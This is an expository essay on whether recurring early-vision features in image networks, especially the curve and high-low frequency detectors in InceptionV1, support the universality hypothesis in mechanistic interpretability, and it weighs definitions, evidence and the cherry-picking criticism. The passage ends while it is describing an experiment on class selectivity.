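# What recurring early vision features can and cannot show about universality in neural networks

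## The early vision findings and how they were obtained

The universality hypothesis is the claim that separately trained artificial neural networks develop analogous internal parts, which represent the same properties of the input and compute them through similar arrangements of weights. The claim matters most to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the numbers inside a trained network to work out what algorithm it runs. Analysing even one network takes a great deal of work. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can reuse much of that work on the next network instead of more or less starting again.

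The best-known support for universality comes from image recognition. Networks of quite different design tend to have edge detectors in their first layer, and detectors for curves and some less obvious patterns a few layers later. Researchers call these first few layers early vision. The usual reference is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by a group then at OpenAI. It makes three claims: that features are the basic unit of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and, third, universality, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The essay calls all three speculative and models them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

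### Image networks in brief

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes this grid through a series of layers, each of which takes the output of the layer before it and produces a new set of grids. In a convolutional network, a neuron is one small filter of weights that the layer applies at every position of the image. At position $p$, neuron $k$ has the activation

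$$a_k(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c,\,d} w_{k,c,d}\; x_c(p+d)\Big)$$

where $x_c(p+d)$ is the output of neuron $c$ in the previous layer at a small offset $d$ from $p$, the $w$ are the weights, and $b_k$ is a constant. A positive weight means that activity at that offset excites the neuron, and a negative weight means that it inhibits the neuron. The outer step, which replaces any negative total by zero, goes by the name ReLU. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is above zero. Since the filter is the same everywhere, a neuron that responds to a vertical edge in one corner of a photograph responds to it in the other corners too. And since each filter covers a patch of the layer below, neurons in later layers depend on larger and larger areas of the image.

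Training sets these weights, starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps so that the last layer correctly labels more and more of the training photographs. It does not directly reward edge or curve detection, which is why it is interesting that such detectors appear.

Most of the findings here come from InceptionV1. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that this network won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest on a large collection of labelled photographs. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, including 1,056 in its first five layers, which are named conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b. The last two layers are the important ones for what follows, and Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, give their sizes as 256 and 480 neurons.

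Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input whose value measures how much of some property is present. They take features to be directions in a layer's activation space, so a feature has the form $f = v \cdot a$, where $a$ is the list of all activations in the layer and $v$ is a list of coefficients. A single neuron is the special case in which $v$ has one non-zero entry. The early vision work mostly treats single neurons as features, which is convenient but fails for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

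A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them. The standard example links the simple curve detectors in mixed3a to the fuller ones in mixed3b. The weights from a mixed3a detector to a mixed3b detector form a 5×5 grid. When the two detectors are tuned to similar orientations, the positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around them. The mixed3b detector therefore adds up evidence, at each point of the arc, for a short piece of curve tangent to it. When the two are tuned to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. Across the family of curve detectors, the pattern of weights rotates with the detectors' orientation.

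### What the detectors respond to

A Gabor filter is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out at its borders. It responds where brightness changes across a line of one particular orientation, which makes it an edge detector. Gabor filters usually come in pairs, each the negative of the other, because a single filter catches edges only at some offsets and its negative fills the holes. Together with colour-contrast detectors they make up most of the first layer in image networks, and Olah and colleagues treat this as common ground that needs no further argument. (InceptionV1 is, a little awkwardly, one of the less tidy cases: its first-layer filters are messier than those of other networks, probably because it predates some techniques that help training reach the early layers.)

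The second layer combines Gabor filters of similar orientation, so the response depends little on an edge's exact position or on which side is dark. In the third layer, about a quarter of the neurons respond to longer single lines, and the first tiny curve detectors appear.

Curve detectors respond to curved lines and boundaries. Olah and colleagues exclude neurons that use curves to detect circles, spirals or S-shapes, and neurons that respond to straight lines or sharp corners. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b respond most strongly to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. They respond more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour. They also respond more when small lines stick out at right angles from the curve, an effect the researchers named combing, though its cause remains unclear.

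High-low frequency detectors respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine, busy texture and the other side is smooth. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, found fifteen of them in mixed3a, again in a family that spans all orientations. A typical trigger is a sharp foreground against a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, but the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen can also trigger them. These neurons therefore often fire at object boundaries, although they are not boundary detectors. In the next layer, they mainly supply one of several cues to neurons that do detect boundaries.

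Nobody on the team had expected this second family, so it is harder to accuse them of finding what they wanted to find. That charge could more easily be made about curve detectors, because curves are an obvious thing for a vision system to pick out.

### Seven tests, all in one network

Before asking whether other networks have curve detectors, one has to know that InceptionV1 has them. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments:

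1. Feature visualization. An optimization procedure starts from noise and alters the image until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. For these neurons the outcome is reliably a curve. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the authors count this as causal evidence.
2. Dataset examples. The ImageNet photographs that excite a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that excite it moderately contain flatter, broken or slightly rotated ones.
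3. Synthetic examples. Drawn curves of varying orientation, curvature and background excite the neuron only near its preferred orientation. Straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
4. Joint tuning. As one rotates a photograph that excites one curve detector, that neuron gradually falls silent and the next one in the family starts to fire.
5. Implementation. The weights leading into the neuron amount to a readable procedure for detecting curves.
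6. Use. The later neurons that draw on curve detectors are ones for which curves are plainly relevant, such as detectors of circles and spirals.
7. A handwritten circuit. Someone who understands the procedure can set all the weights by hand and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

The group then spent months studying the ten curve neurons of mixed3b. Because some of the experiments needed a lot of manual work, most of the detailed measurements cover a single neuron, 3b:379. Before the ReLU step, this neuron has an average value of about −200, and it rises above zero in only 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sampled images evenly across the range of activations. Without seeing their activations, he sorted over 800 of them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves more than 45 degrees off the preferred orientation. The groups separated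 cleanly by activation, with the curves at the top and the misoriented curves at the bottom.

There is a catch, and the researchers raised it themselves. Strong activations are so rare that, of all the images one would label as curves, most seem to fall where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. They put this down at least partly to labelling error and the rarity of clear curves, and they declined to publish a precision-recall curve because such errors would dominate the recall figure. What they offered was a measure that weights each activation level by its size as well as its frequency:

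$$\text{share due to curves} = \frac{\sum_a a\; p(a)\; P(\text{curve} \mid a)}{\sum_a a\; p(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is how often activation $a$ occurs, and the sums run over the levels at which the neuron fires. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves together account for 55% of the neuron's expected activation, far more than their share of ordinary image patches. The researchers attribute the other 45% to noise and labelling mistakes, and they have some evidence for this. When they traced which earlier neurons had driven 3b:379 on images labelled as unrelated, many of those images turned out to contain faint curves that the labeller had missed. However, the labeller and the people who corrected the labels belonged to the team that had proposed the hypothesis, so labels from an outsider would have made the figure more reliable.

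The best synthetic drawings raised the activation of curve neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their dataset average. Responses were strongest at the orientation and curvature that feature visualization had suggested. But the detectors are also brittle, since barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) wrote a circuit by hand and compared its curve neurons with those of InceptionV1. The artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test because the reconstruction involves around 50,000 parameters, and a wrong account of the mechanism would most likely have produced a circuit that did not work. However, the copy lacks the original's tolerance for differences in colour and texture.

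The ten neurons were expected to cover the full circle of orientations, but their measured responses leave two large gaps. The researchers explained these in part by other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations at once. Later, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Some of those directions were additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the family. Even in the field's best-studied case, then, looking only at single neurons had missed some of the features.

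The evidence that 3b:379 and related neurons detect curves is about as strong as such evidence gets. Olah and colleagues concede that the tests cannot rule out a second stimulus, but they reasonably argue that any such stimulus must be rare or weak. All seven tests were run on InceptionV1, so they are not evidence about universality.

### The sightings in other networks

The 2020 essay offers much less evidence that other networks contain the same features. It has two rows of pictures, one of curve detectors and one of high-low frequency detectors, with examples from four networks: AlexNet, whose success in 2012 set off the wave of work on deep image recognition; InceptionV1; VGG19, a deep stack of plain convolutional layers; and ResNetV2-50, a residual network, in which shortcuts carry each layer's input past it and add it to the output. A few sentences of accompanying text report that a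 couple of low-level features seem to form in a variety of architectures, including InceptionV3, and in models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. The text also reports these features in plain convolutional networks that the group trained from scratch on ImageNet. Elsewhere, the essay says the group found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model it examined carefully.

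The essay does not say how many networks the group looked at, how many neurons it checked in each, or how similar two features had to be to count as a match. It reports the seven tests only for curve detectors in InceptionV1.

"Zoom In" calls its evidence for universality "anecdotal" and explains that too little work had gone into comparing networks to give confident answers. It also describes what proper evidence would require. The first step would be to characterize several features and show that the same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. For instance, a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would fire on many of the same photographs but are different features. The second step would be to find analogous features over several layers of several models and show that the same structure of weights connects them in each. The paper concludes that the universality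 hypothesis is likely true, but that it remained to be seen whether the low-level features were "the exception or the rule".

The essay reported universality as a suspicion, gave two examples, and described the experiment that would test it. Later writers often cite it as though it had established universality.

### What came of the planned comparison

The researchers planned to run something like that experiment. They had begun a single paper on curve neurons, then split it into three, on the neurons' behaviour, their circuits, and comparison between models. The first two were published in 2020 and January 2021. The third is not among the nine articles listed in the Circuits thread, the series that *Zoom In* opened. The journal that hosted the thread announced a one-year hiatus in July 2021, citing burnout among its volunteer editors, but still allowed existing threads to add articles (Distill,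 2021). It is not known whether the hiatus had anything to do with the missing paper.

For curve detectors, the published comparison in the thread consists of the row of pictures and some passing remarks. One remark is that combing, the odd preference for small perpendicular lines, seems to occur in the curve detectors of many models, including ones trained on Places365. The presence of curve detectors in two networks is weak evidence that they work alike inside, because curves might be useful to any network that recognizes objects. A shared quirk with no obvious purpose, such as combing, is better evidence of a shared mechanism, but the remark includes no measurement or count of models.

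Schubert and colleagues' article has a short section on high-low frequency detectors in other networks, which is the closest thing to the promised comparison. They found individual neurons of this kind in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all at a similar depth, 29% to 33% of the way through the network. In each network, the neurons form a family that covers all orientations.

They also examined the weights leading into these detectors. In InceptionV1, they had used a matrix factorization to split these weights into two components, one from earlier neurons that respond to fine texture in general and one from those that respond to smooth texture. The network builds a high-low frequency detector by placing the fine-texture component on one side of the receptive field and the smooth-texture component on the other, with the signs reversed across the boundary. The same factorization gave the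 same two components in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. This partly meets the standard set in 2020, because it compares how the feature is built as well as what it responds to.

| Network | Pictured by Olah and colleagues | High-low frequency detectors shown by Schubert and colleagues | Same two weight components |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | both families | yes, at about 33% depth | yes |
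| AlexNet | both families | yes, at about 29% depth | yes |
| ResNetV2-50 | both families | yes, at about 29% depth | yes |
| VGG19 | both families | no | not reported |
| InceptionV3 | no, named in the text only | no | yes |
| InceptionV4 | no | yes, at about 33% depth | not reported |
| Networks trained on Places365 | no, named in the text only | three candidate neurons in one AlexNet | not reported |

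Apart from InceptionV1 itself, only AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 have an entry in every column. On this evidence, Schubert and colleagues wrote that high-low frequency detectors "seem to be the rule". The phrase echoes the question left open in 2020, which was whether recurring low-level features are typical of features in general. The later finding is narrower because it shows only that one low-level feature recurs in several convolutional networks.

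The thread also contains comparative evidence about how features group together. The designers of AlexNet split its first two layers into two branches that cannot exchange information, so they could train it on two graphics processors. Black-and-white Gabor filters gathered in one branch and colour detectors in the other. Voss and colleagues report the same division after retraining AlexNet, after splitting the early layers of other architectures in the same way, and after training on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Retraining is a useful check that the two rows of pictures lack, because it shows that the result does not depend on one random start. However, this evidence concerns the first layer, where hardly anyone doubted that networks agree. For branches that specialize in curves, Voss and colleagues again say that they have seen the pattern recur "anecdotally", and InceptionV1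 is the only case they characterized carefully. Much larger comparisons now exist, such as *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), which covers 162 models.

Early readers were mostly enthusiastic about the essay but had some reservations. One worried that researchers would become good at telling stories about 95% of a network's weights while missing something important in the other 5%. A reviewer who admired the thoroughness of the curve work still judged universality the most speculative of the three claims and saw no direct support for it. Another reader thought the success of residual networks was evidence against the essay's whole account, since a very deep stack of layers with shortcuts looks more like a continuous adjustment of the data than a sequence of steps a person could follow. The high-low frequency detectors in ResNetV2-50 partly answer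 this objection, because they show that a residual network can build an understandable feature from understandable parts. But these detectors are less than a third of the way up the network, and the objection applies most strongly to the layers above them.

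## What "universal" can mean, and the argument that rests on early vision

The 2020 essay states the universality hypothesis in one line, which does not specify how similar two features or circuits must be to count as analogous, or which models and tasks the claim covers. Researchers have since answered both questions in different ways, so two papers can reach opposite conclusions about universality even if they agree about every network involved.

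### Four claims that share the name

Researchers use "universality" for at least four claims:

- The same features recur. In the glossary that Olah and colleagues supply, a universal feature is one that reliably forms across different models and tasks.
- The same circuits recur, so that similar weights connect those features.
- Networks carry out the same algorithm, possibly with different parts.
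- The overall geometry is alike: inputs whose activations lie close together in one network also lie close together in another.

Some definitions combine these. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), an early study that trained several networks and matched their neurons, used "convergence" for cases where either individual features were similar or groups of features spanned similar spaces.

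The claim about circuits is the most demanding. Two networks with the same circuit also share its features and its algorithm. The reverse does not hold, as a very small example shows. Let $p$ and $q$ each be 1 or 0, and suppose a network has to report whether exactly one of them is on. Two networks can do this with two hidden neurons each:

$$y_A = \mathrm{ReLU}(p+q) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q-1), \qquad y_B = \mathrm{ReLU}(p-q) + \mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$$

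| Input | Hidden neurons of A | Hidden neurons of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither on | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| only $p$ on | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| only $q$ on | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| both on | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network A counts how many inputs are on and subtracts when the count reaches two. Network B has one neuron for $p$ without $q$ and another for $q$ without $p$. The two networks give the same output for every input, but no hidden neuron in A has a counterpart in B. The geometry also differs, since A's hidden layer does not distinguish $p$ alone from $q$ alone, while B's does not distinguish both inputs being off from both being on.

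A and B carry out the same algorithm if we describe it as "detect exactly one", but they differ step by step. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of case to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which one programmer might write with a queue and another with a linked list. Earlier researchers had found different circuits in networks trained to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, and this had counted against universality. McCracken and colleagues describe the same circuits as versions of one abstract algorithm, which makes them consistent with universality. So part of the dispute was about how finely to describe what the networks do.

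Geometry and features can also come apart. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work this out for networks with two layers and no ReLU step, whose output is $W_2 W_1 x$ and whose hidden activations are $h = W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, one can replace the weights as follows without changing the output:

$$W_1 \to Q W_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2 Q^{-1}, \qquad \text{since} \quad W_2 Q^{-1} Q W_1 = W_2 W_1$$

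Suppose one hidden neuron detects curves and the other detects fur. If $Q$ multiplies the curve neuron's activation by ten, both neurons still detect the same features, but the geometry changes because an image with a curve now lies ten times as far from a blank image. If $Q$ instead rotates the two axes by 45 degrees, every distance stays the same, but each neuron now mixes curves and fur. Someone who inspected single neurons would then find a curve detector only in the first network, but someone who looked for directions would find one in both, because an exact match of all distances guarantees that each direction in one network has a counterpart in the other.

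Braun and colleagues show that this freedom can be nearly total by arranging one network's hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while keeping its output correct. But they also prove that among the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, the training data fix the geometry except for a rotation or reflection. Networks with a ReLU step are less free to rotate, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that such a step favors features that line up with neurons but does not require them to.

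Comparing behaviour can therefore show that two networks differ internally, but it cannot show that they are the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of measures, notes that two networks that behave differently must have different representations at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone explains the difference.

Even "the geometry is alike" covers claims of different strength. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank similarity tests, calling one stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Agreement on all distances is at the top, and agreement on each input's nearest neighbours is near the bottom. They apply this ranking to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation. They argue that the conjecture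 is about the strongest kind of similarity, while its original evidence comes from tests near the bottom. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected similarity scores for chance and found that only the agreement on near neighbours clearly remained. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction may have removed the wider trend, so they regard the question as open.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways circuits in two networks might correspond: what a component does, where it sits, when in training it forms, how it interacts with other components, and which region of weight space or activation space it occupies. Trott treats function as the minimum, and the other four can vary separately. In small language models, he found that attention heads that attend to the previous word fragment formed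 at about the same point in training but not reliably in the same layer.

### The weak and strong forms

The most common division is between a strong and a weak form of universality. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) introduced it in *A Toy Model of Universality*, for small networks that learn to combine elements of mathematical groups. In the strong form, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. In the weak form, models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They found that all their networks used the same algorithm, but built it from features that varied with the random starting point. They concluded that only the weak form held for these networks.

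Bereska and Gavves give similar definitions with more conditions. In their weak form, models generally converge on analogous solutions that follow common principles, but the specific features and circuits can vary with random seeds, architecture and training settings. In their strong form, the same *core* features and circuits arise in all models trained with similar techniques on similar tasks and data. They judge that the evidence supports only the weak form, citing the group experiments.

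Both forms are harder to test than they look. Someone can defend the strong form by calling any feature that fails to recur peripheral, unless they say beforehand which features count as "core". The weak form is hard to test because a sufficiently abstract description will make almost any two successful networks look alike. The work on modular addition avoids this problem by stating its abstract algorithm precisely enough to predict how many distinct frequencies the networks will use. Without such a prediction, the claim that networks share common principles is very difficult to refute.

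The conditions in the strong form also limit what it could show about language models, because an image classifier and a language model do not have similar tasks or data. Even if the strong form were true, it would not follow that anything found in InceptionV1 also exists in a language model. The inference from early vision needs the 2020 wording, "across models and tasks", which is wider in this respect.

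### Some features or most, similar networks or any

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training dataset, which helps in stating the scope of a universality claim. The narrowest claim covers models that differ only in the seed, which sets the initial parameters. Wider claims cover models that also differ in architecture, and still wider ones cover models that differ in training data too. At any of these scopes, the claim may concern some features, most of them, or all.

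The weakest version of universality, that some features recur across image networks, is true because Gabor filters recur in the first layer. The strongest, that all features recur in any network trained on any data, is false, since a network trained only on text does not need a fur detector. The serious disagreements are about claims in between, such as that most features recur among networks trained on the same kind of data.

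"Most" also depends on what we count. Two networks might share most of their frequently active features but differ in thousands of rare ones. They might also share most of their interpretable neurons but differ in the features that are spread over several neurons.

Narrowing the claim makes it easier to believe but less useful. If features recurred only across seeds of one architecture, researchers could be confident that a finding was not a fluke of one training run, but they would still have to start again whenever the architecture changed.

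### The argument in five premises

Olah and colleagues do not present a formal argument. They begin with the accepted case of Gabor filters and ask whether, once one grants that later layers contain meaningful features, it would be surprising for the same ones to form there too. They then ask whether it would not be natural for those features to connect in the same ways. Spelled out, and extended to the networks that people now most want to understand, the reasoning needs roughly these premises:

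1. The detectors exist in the networks examined.
2. They are the same feature in each of those networks.
3. They are typical of what those networks contain.
4. The networks examined are typical of neural networks.
5. Whatever makes the detectors recur also operates in deeper layers and in other kinds of data.

The conclusion is that findings from one network should transfer to others, for instance to language models.

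The existence premise is false if a supposed curve detector actually responds to something that tends to accompany curves. The seven tests make this unlikely in InceptionV1. In the other networks the evidence is mostly pictures, so the premise has the least support in the networks the comparison depends on.

Two neurons in different networks do not detect the same feature if they fire on many of the same images for different reasons. A high-low frequency detector and a true boundary detector would both respond to a sharp bird against a blurred hedge, for example. A milder failure occurs if the neurons detect the same feature but the networks build them differently, which would undermine the claim about circuits but not the claim about features. Later writers do not always separate the two claims. Chughtai and colleagues credit the 2020 essay with showing that the circuits behind the recurring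 detectors are analogous, but Schubert and colleagues compared the weights later, and only for one family of detectors.

The third premise generalizes from a sample of features. The curve detectors are about 2% of the neurons in mixed3b, and the high-low frequency detectors are about 6% of those in mixed3a. A small sample can be representative, but researchers noticed these neurons partly because they could interpret them. If interpretable neurons are also the most likely to recur, generalizing from this sample overstates how much networks share.

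The fourth premise rests on a sample of networks. Trott points out that nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would look like, and that the available models exist because they served some research or commercial purpose. His point also applies to image networks. The premise is false if the examined networks agree because of something they share that many other networks lack. The four networks in the essay's rows of pictures all use convolution and all learned to label photographs.

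The last premise concerns causes, and the inference from edge filters to language models depends mostly on it. Some possible causes would operate in any network. Braun and colleagues show that networks whose output must withstand noise in their weights have to adopt a geometry that reflects the task, a result that is not specific to images. Other causes, such as the abundance of edges in photographs, would operate only in some networks. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue that representations align because systems develop under overlapping constraints, and that it is premature to claim convergence on a single best representation. If they are right, we should expect image classifiers to agree with one another, but that agreement gives little reason to expect image classifiers to agree with language models.

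An argument with five plausible premises can still be weak. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, granting those before it, would give all five together about a 33% chance. The conclusion could also be true for other reasons, so this figure measures only how much support early vision gives it. For example, *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports that, across five model families, a direction found in one language model can steer or read another about as well as the second model's own direction. That evidence does not depend on curve detectors, but it covers only linear directions and leaves circuits and the features found by sparse autoencoders untested.

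### What depends on the answer

Olah and colleagues thought circuits would still be worth studying if universality failed, but that the extent of universality would determine what form the research should take. They compared a failure of universality to a world in which every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins. Biologists in that world might reasonably give up on studying cells in general and focus on a few important species. If universality is true in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new network. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society and "hope they stop changing every year". If the truth is somewhere in between, some lessons would transfer between networks, and researchers would have to learn others from scratch.

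Chughtai and colleagues mainly ask whether small models are worth studying at all. If universality holds, insights from networks small enough to analyze completely will carry over to the large models people use. If it fails, small models may still teach some general principles, but researchers should put more effort into automated methods that work directly on large models. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) raises the more troubling possibility that, if small networks can learn entirely unrelated circuits for one task, a large language model might contain many such circuits for the same task at once, and finding them all could be very hard even within that single model.

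The periodic table of features might still be possible even if the strong form of universality is false. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that it could list the features networks are able to learn, with each network using only some of them. Researchers could use such a table to decide what to look for, though they would still have to check which of the listed features a given network has.

One objection is that automation makes the question less important, because software that could map any new model with little effort would leave little need to reuse old maps. Trott answers that researchers would still need a theory of how models resemble each other to make sense of so many maps. That seems right about understanding, but automation would still weaken the practical case for universality, which rests partly on saving labour.

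Researchers can save some of this labour even if the same circuits do not recur. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two language models built for programming and ranked constructs such as loops and imports by how much dedicated circuitry each received. The rankings agreed moderately, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, but one model processed the constructs mainly around layers 17 to 19 and the other around layers 6 and 7. A researcher moving from one model to the other could keep the list of constructs worth looking for but would have to locate each one again. Two models are too few to show whether a third would fit the pattern, and similar rankings are a much weaker form of agreement than recurring features.

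## Were the neurons chosen because they were easy to understand?

The seven tests support the claim that some neurons in InceptionV1 are clean curve detectors. One good example proves that claim, no matter how the example was found. But the argument from early vision also assumes that the recurring detectors are typical of what the networks contain. That is closer to claiming that most neurons in InceptionV1 are like these curve detectors, and the evidence for such a claim depends heavily on how the neurons were chosen.

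The chosen neurons only have to be typical in how often they recur. A messy neuron could recur just as reliably as a clean one. But if clean neurons recur more often, a researcher who looks only at those could greatly overestimate the overall rate. Suppose one neuron in five is clean, and clean neurons have counterparts in other networks 90% of the time, while the others have them only 10% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, but the researcher would report 90%.

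### Ten neurons out of 480

Suppose that all ten of the curve detectors in mixed3b had exact counterparts in every other image network, which is more than anyone has shown. If researchers check $m$ of a layer's $n$ neurons and find that $k$ of them recur, the recurring share $r$ of the whole layer must satisfy

$$\frac{k}{n} \;\le\; r \;\le\; \frac{n-(m-k)}{n}$$

With $n = 480$ and $m = k = 10$, $r$ could be anywhere from 2.1% to 100%, because any number of the other 470 neurons, from none to all, might recur.

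Ten neurons drawn at random would be much more informative. If a share $r$ of the layer's neurons recur, the chance that all ten do is about $r^{10}$, which is below 5% whenever $r$ is below 74%. Ten successes would therefore be decent evidence that most of the layer recurs. But the curve detectors are rotated versions of one feature, and a network that has one of them probably has the rest, so they are closer to one draw than to ten. One success in one draw only rules out shares below 5%, at the same 5% level.

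The other well-studied families have denominators too:

| Layer | Neurons in layer | Family | Members | Share of layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters | 28 | 44% |
| mixed3a | 256 | high-low frequency detectors | 15 | 6% |
| mixed3b | 480 | curve detectors | 10 | 2% |

Later layers have more kinds of neuron, so any one family would be small even if every neuron were clean. The falling shares therefore don't show that later layers are messier, but they do mean that a single family represents a smaller part of each later layer.

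### The inventory of early vision

In 2020 the group published an inventory of all the neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, sorted into families. The project grew out of Chris Olah's attempt to spend some time thinking about every neuron in the network. Readers can click on any neuron to see its strongest connections, a feature the group offered partly to address concerns about cherry-picking. The neurons used in the universality argument may still be a poor sample, but the inventory includes the neurons that argument left out.

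In the first layer, conv2d0, the inventory supports a claim about how common certain features are. Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item about the inventory, reports that 85% of the filters in this layer fall into two simple categories, line detectors and colour-contrast detectors. That leaves roughly ten of the layer's 64 neurons. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), which used the inventory as a reference, notes an "uncategorized" family in both conv2d0 and the next layer, conv2d1.

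Olah's group wrote that by mixed3b, many neurons have no simple low-level description but are not yet specific to anything high-level. Some seem to be early steps toward detecting animal body parts, but they still respond to many other things.

The uncategorized share also understates how much remains unknown, because knowing a neuron's family is a fairly weak form of understanding. The group called its families ad hoc and suspected that some were real, but described many others as categories of convenience or ones in which it had low confidence. It wrote whole articles about a few neurons but spent only a few minutes on many others. A neuron filed under "textures" counts as categorized, even though it has not gone through anything like the seven tests.

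Later research can have the same gaps. Dey and colleagues wanted an automatic way to find the attributes, such as the angle of an edge, that best account for a layer's activity. They applied independent component analysis, a method for finding directions in the activations that vary independently, to the first two layers of InceptionV1. With 16 components, they recovered every attribute they had predicted from the inventory: the frequency, angle and phase of Gabor filters, and four kinds of colour contrast. This is good evidence that edges and colours organize much of those layers. But they made no predictions for the uncategorized neurons, so the result is not evidence about those neurons. They also warned that people more readily notice attributes they expect, which is a danger when interpreting the resulting images is subjective.

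Some of the leftover neurons may contain familiar features in a mixed form. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* examines neuron 44 of conv2d1, which is uncategorized in the inventory. The sparse autoencoder split its activity into brightness gradients of several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters, the position-tolerant edge detectors of the second layer. If such mixing is common, the features in the inventory could be more typical of the network than a count of clean neurons suggests. However, the paper presents this neuron and a few others as examples and doesn't systematically defend the wider trend, so this too is only a claim that such neurons exist.

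### The charge of cherry-picking

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) give the best-developed criticism of this way of working in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They argue that inspecting visualizations by eye invites cherry-picking, intentional or not, and can act like a Rorschach test that reinforces what the researcher already believes. A vivid image produces a strong feeling of comprehension even when it misrepresents what it depicts. Establishing a general phenomenon would also require checking more models, images and training settings than anyone could inspect by eye.

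They also think that an image of what excites a neuron encourages people to assume too much. One assumption is that the image represents the neuron's behaviour. In a counterexample they borrow from Ferenc Huszár, a neuron responds to random noise, but an optimization procedure may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that excites the neuron most. People may also assume that the neuron handles a clearly defined part of the task, or that its behaviour is representative of the whole network.

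There is little reason to worry that misleading images undermine the work on InceptionV1's curve detectors, since the group also used photographs, drawings, weights and a handwritten circuit. Leavitt and Morcos list Olah and colleagues among many researchers who make claims based solely on visualization or qualitative properties. That criticism seems unfair to the curve detector experiments, though it seems fair when applied to the row of curve detectors pictured in other networks. But no amount of further work on neuron 3b:379 could justify assuming that it represents its network, because that assumption is about the neurons that were not chosen for study.

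Leavitt and Morcos illustrate the need for controls with saliency maps, which are heat maps that are supposed to mark the parts of an image that mattered for a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that many saliency methods gave nearly identical maps after all the network's weights were replaced with random ones. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an ordinary edge detector, and people had found them convincing because edges are meaningful to people. The equivalent control for curve detectors would be to search an untrained network of the same size and count how many plausible ones turn up. *Zoom In* gives no such baseline, and without one it is hard to judge the significance of finding a few neurons that look right in a layer of several hundred.

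### An experiment on selectivity

It could also turn out that the property that makes a neuron stand out to researchers is one the network hardly needs. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this for class selectivity, the extent to which a neuron responds to one category of image more than to the others. They measured it by

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max} + \epsilon}$$

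where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on its most exciting class, $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

Earlier experimenters had mostly removed neurons from finished networks and measured the effect on accuracy. But if several neurons do the same job, removing one may have little effect even if the job is vital. Removal also cannot show whether a network had to learn selective neurons. So Leavitt and Morcos changed the training. To the usual penalty for wrong answers they added a term $-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$, where $\mu_{SI}$ is the class selectivity averaged over the neurons in each layer and then over layers. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. They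 trained three convolutional networks on two collections of small photographs, with 20 random seeds for each setting.

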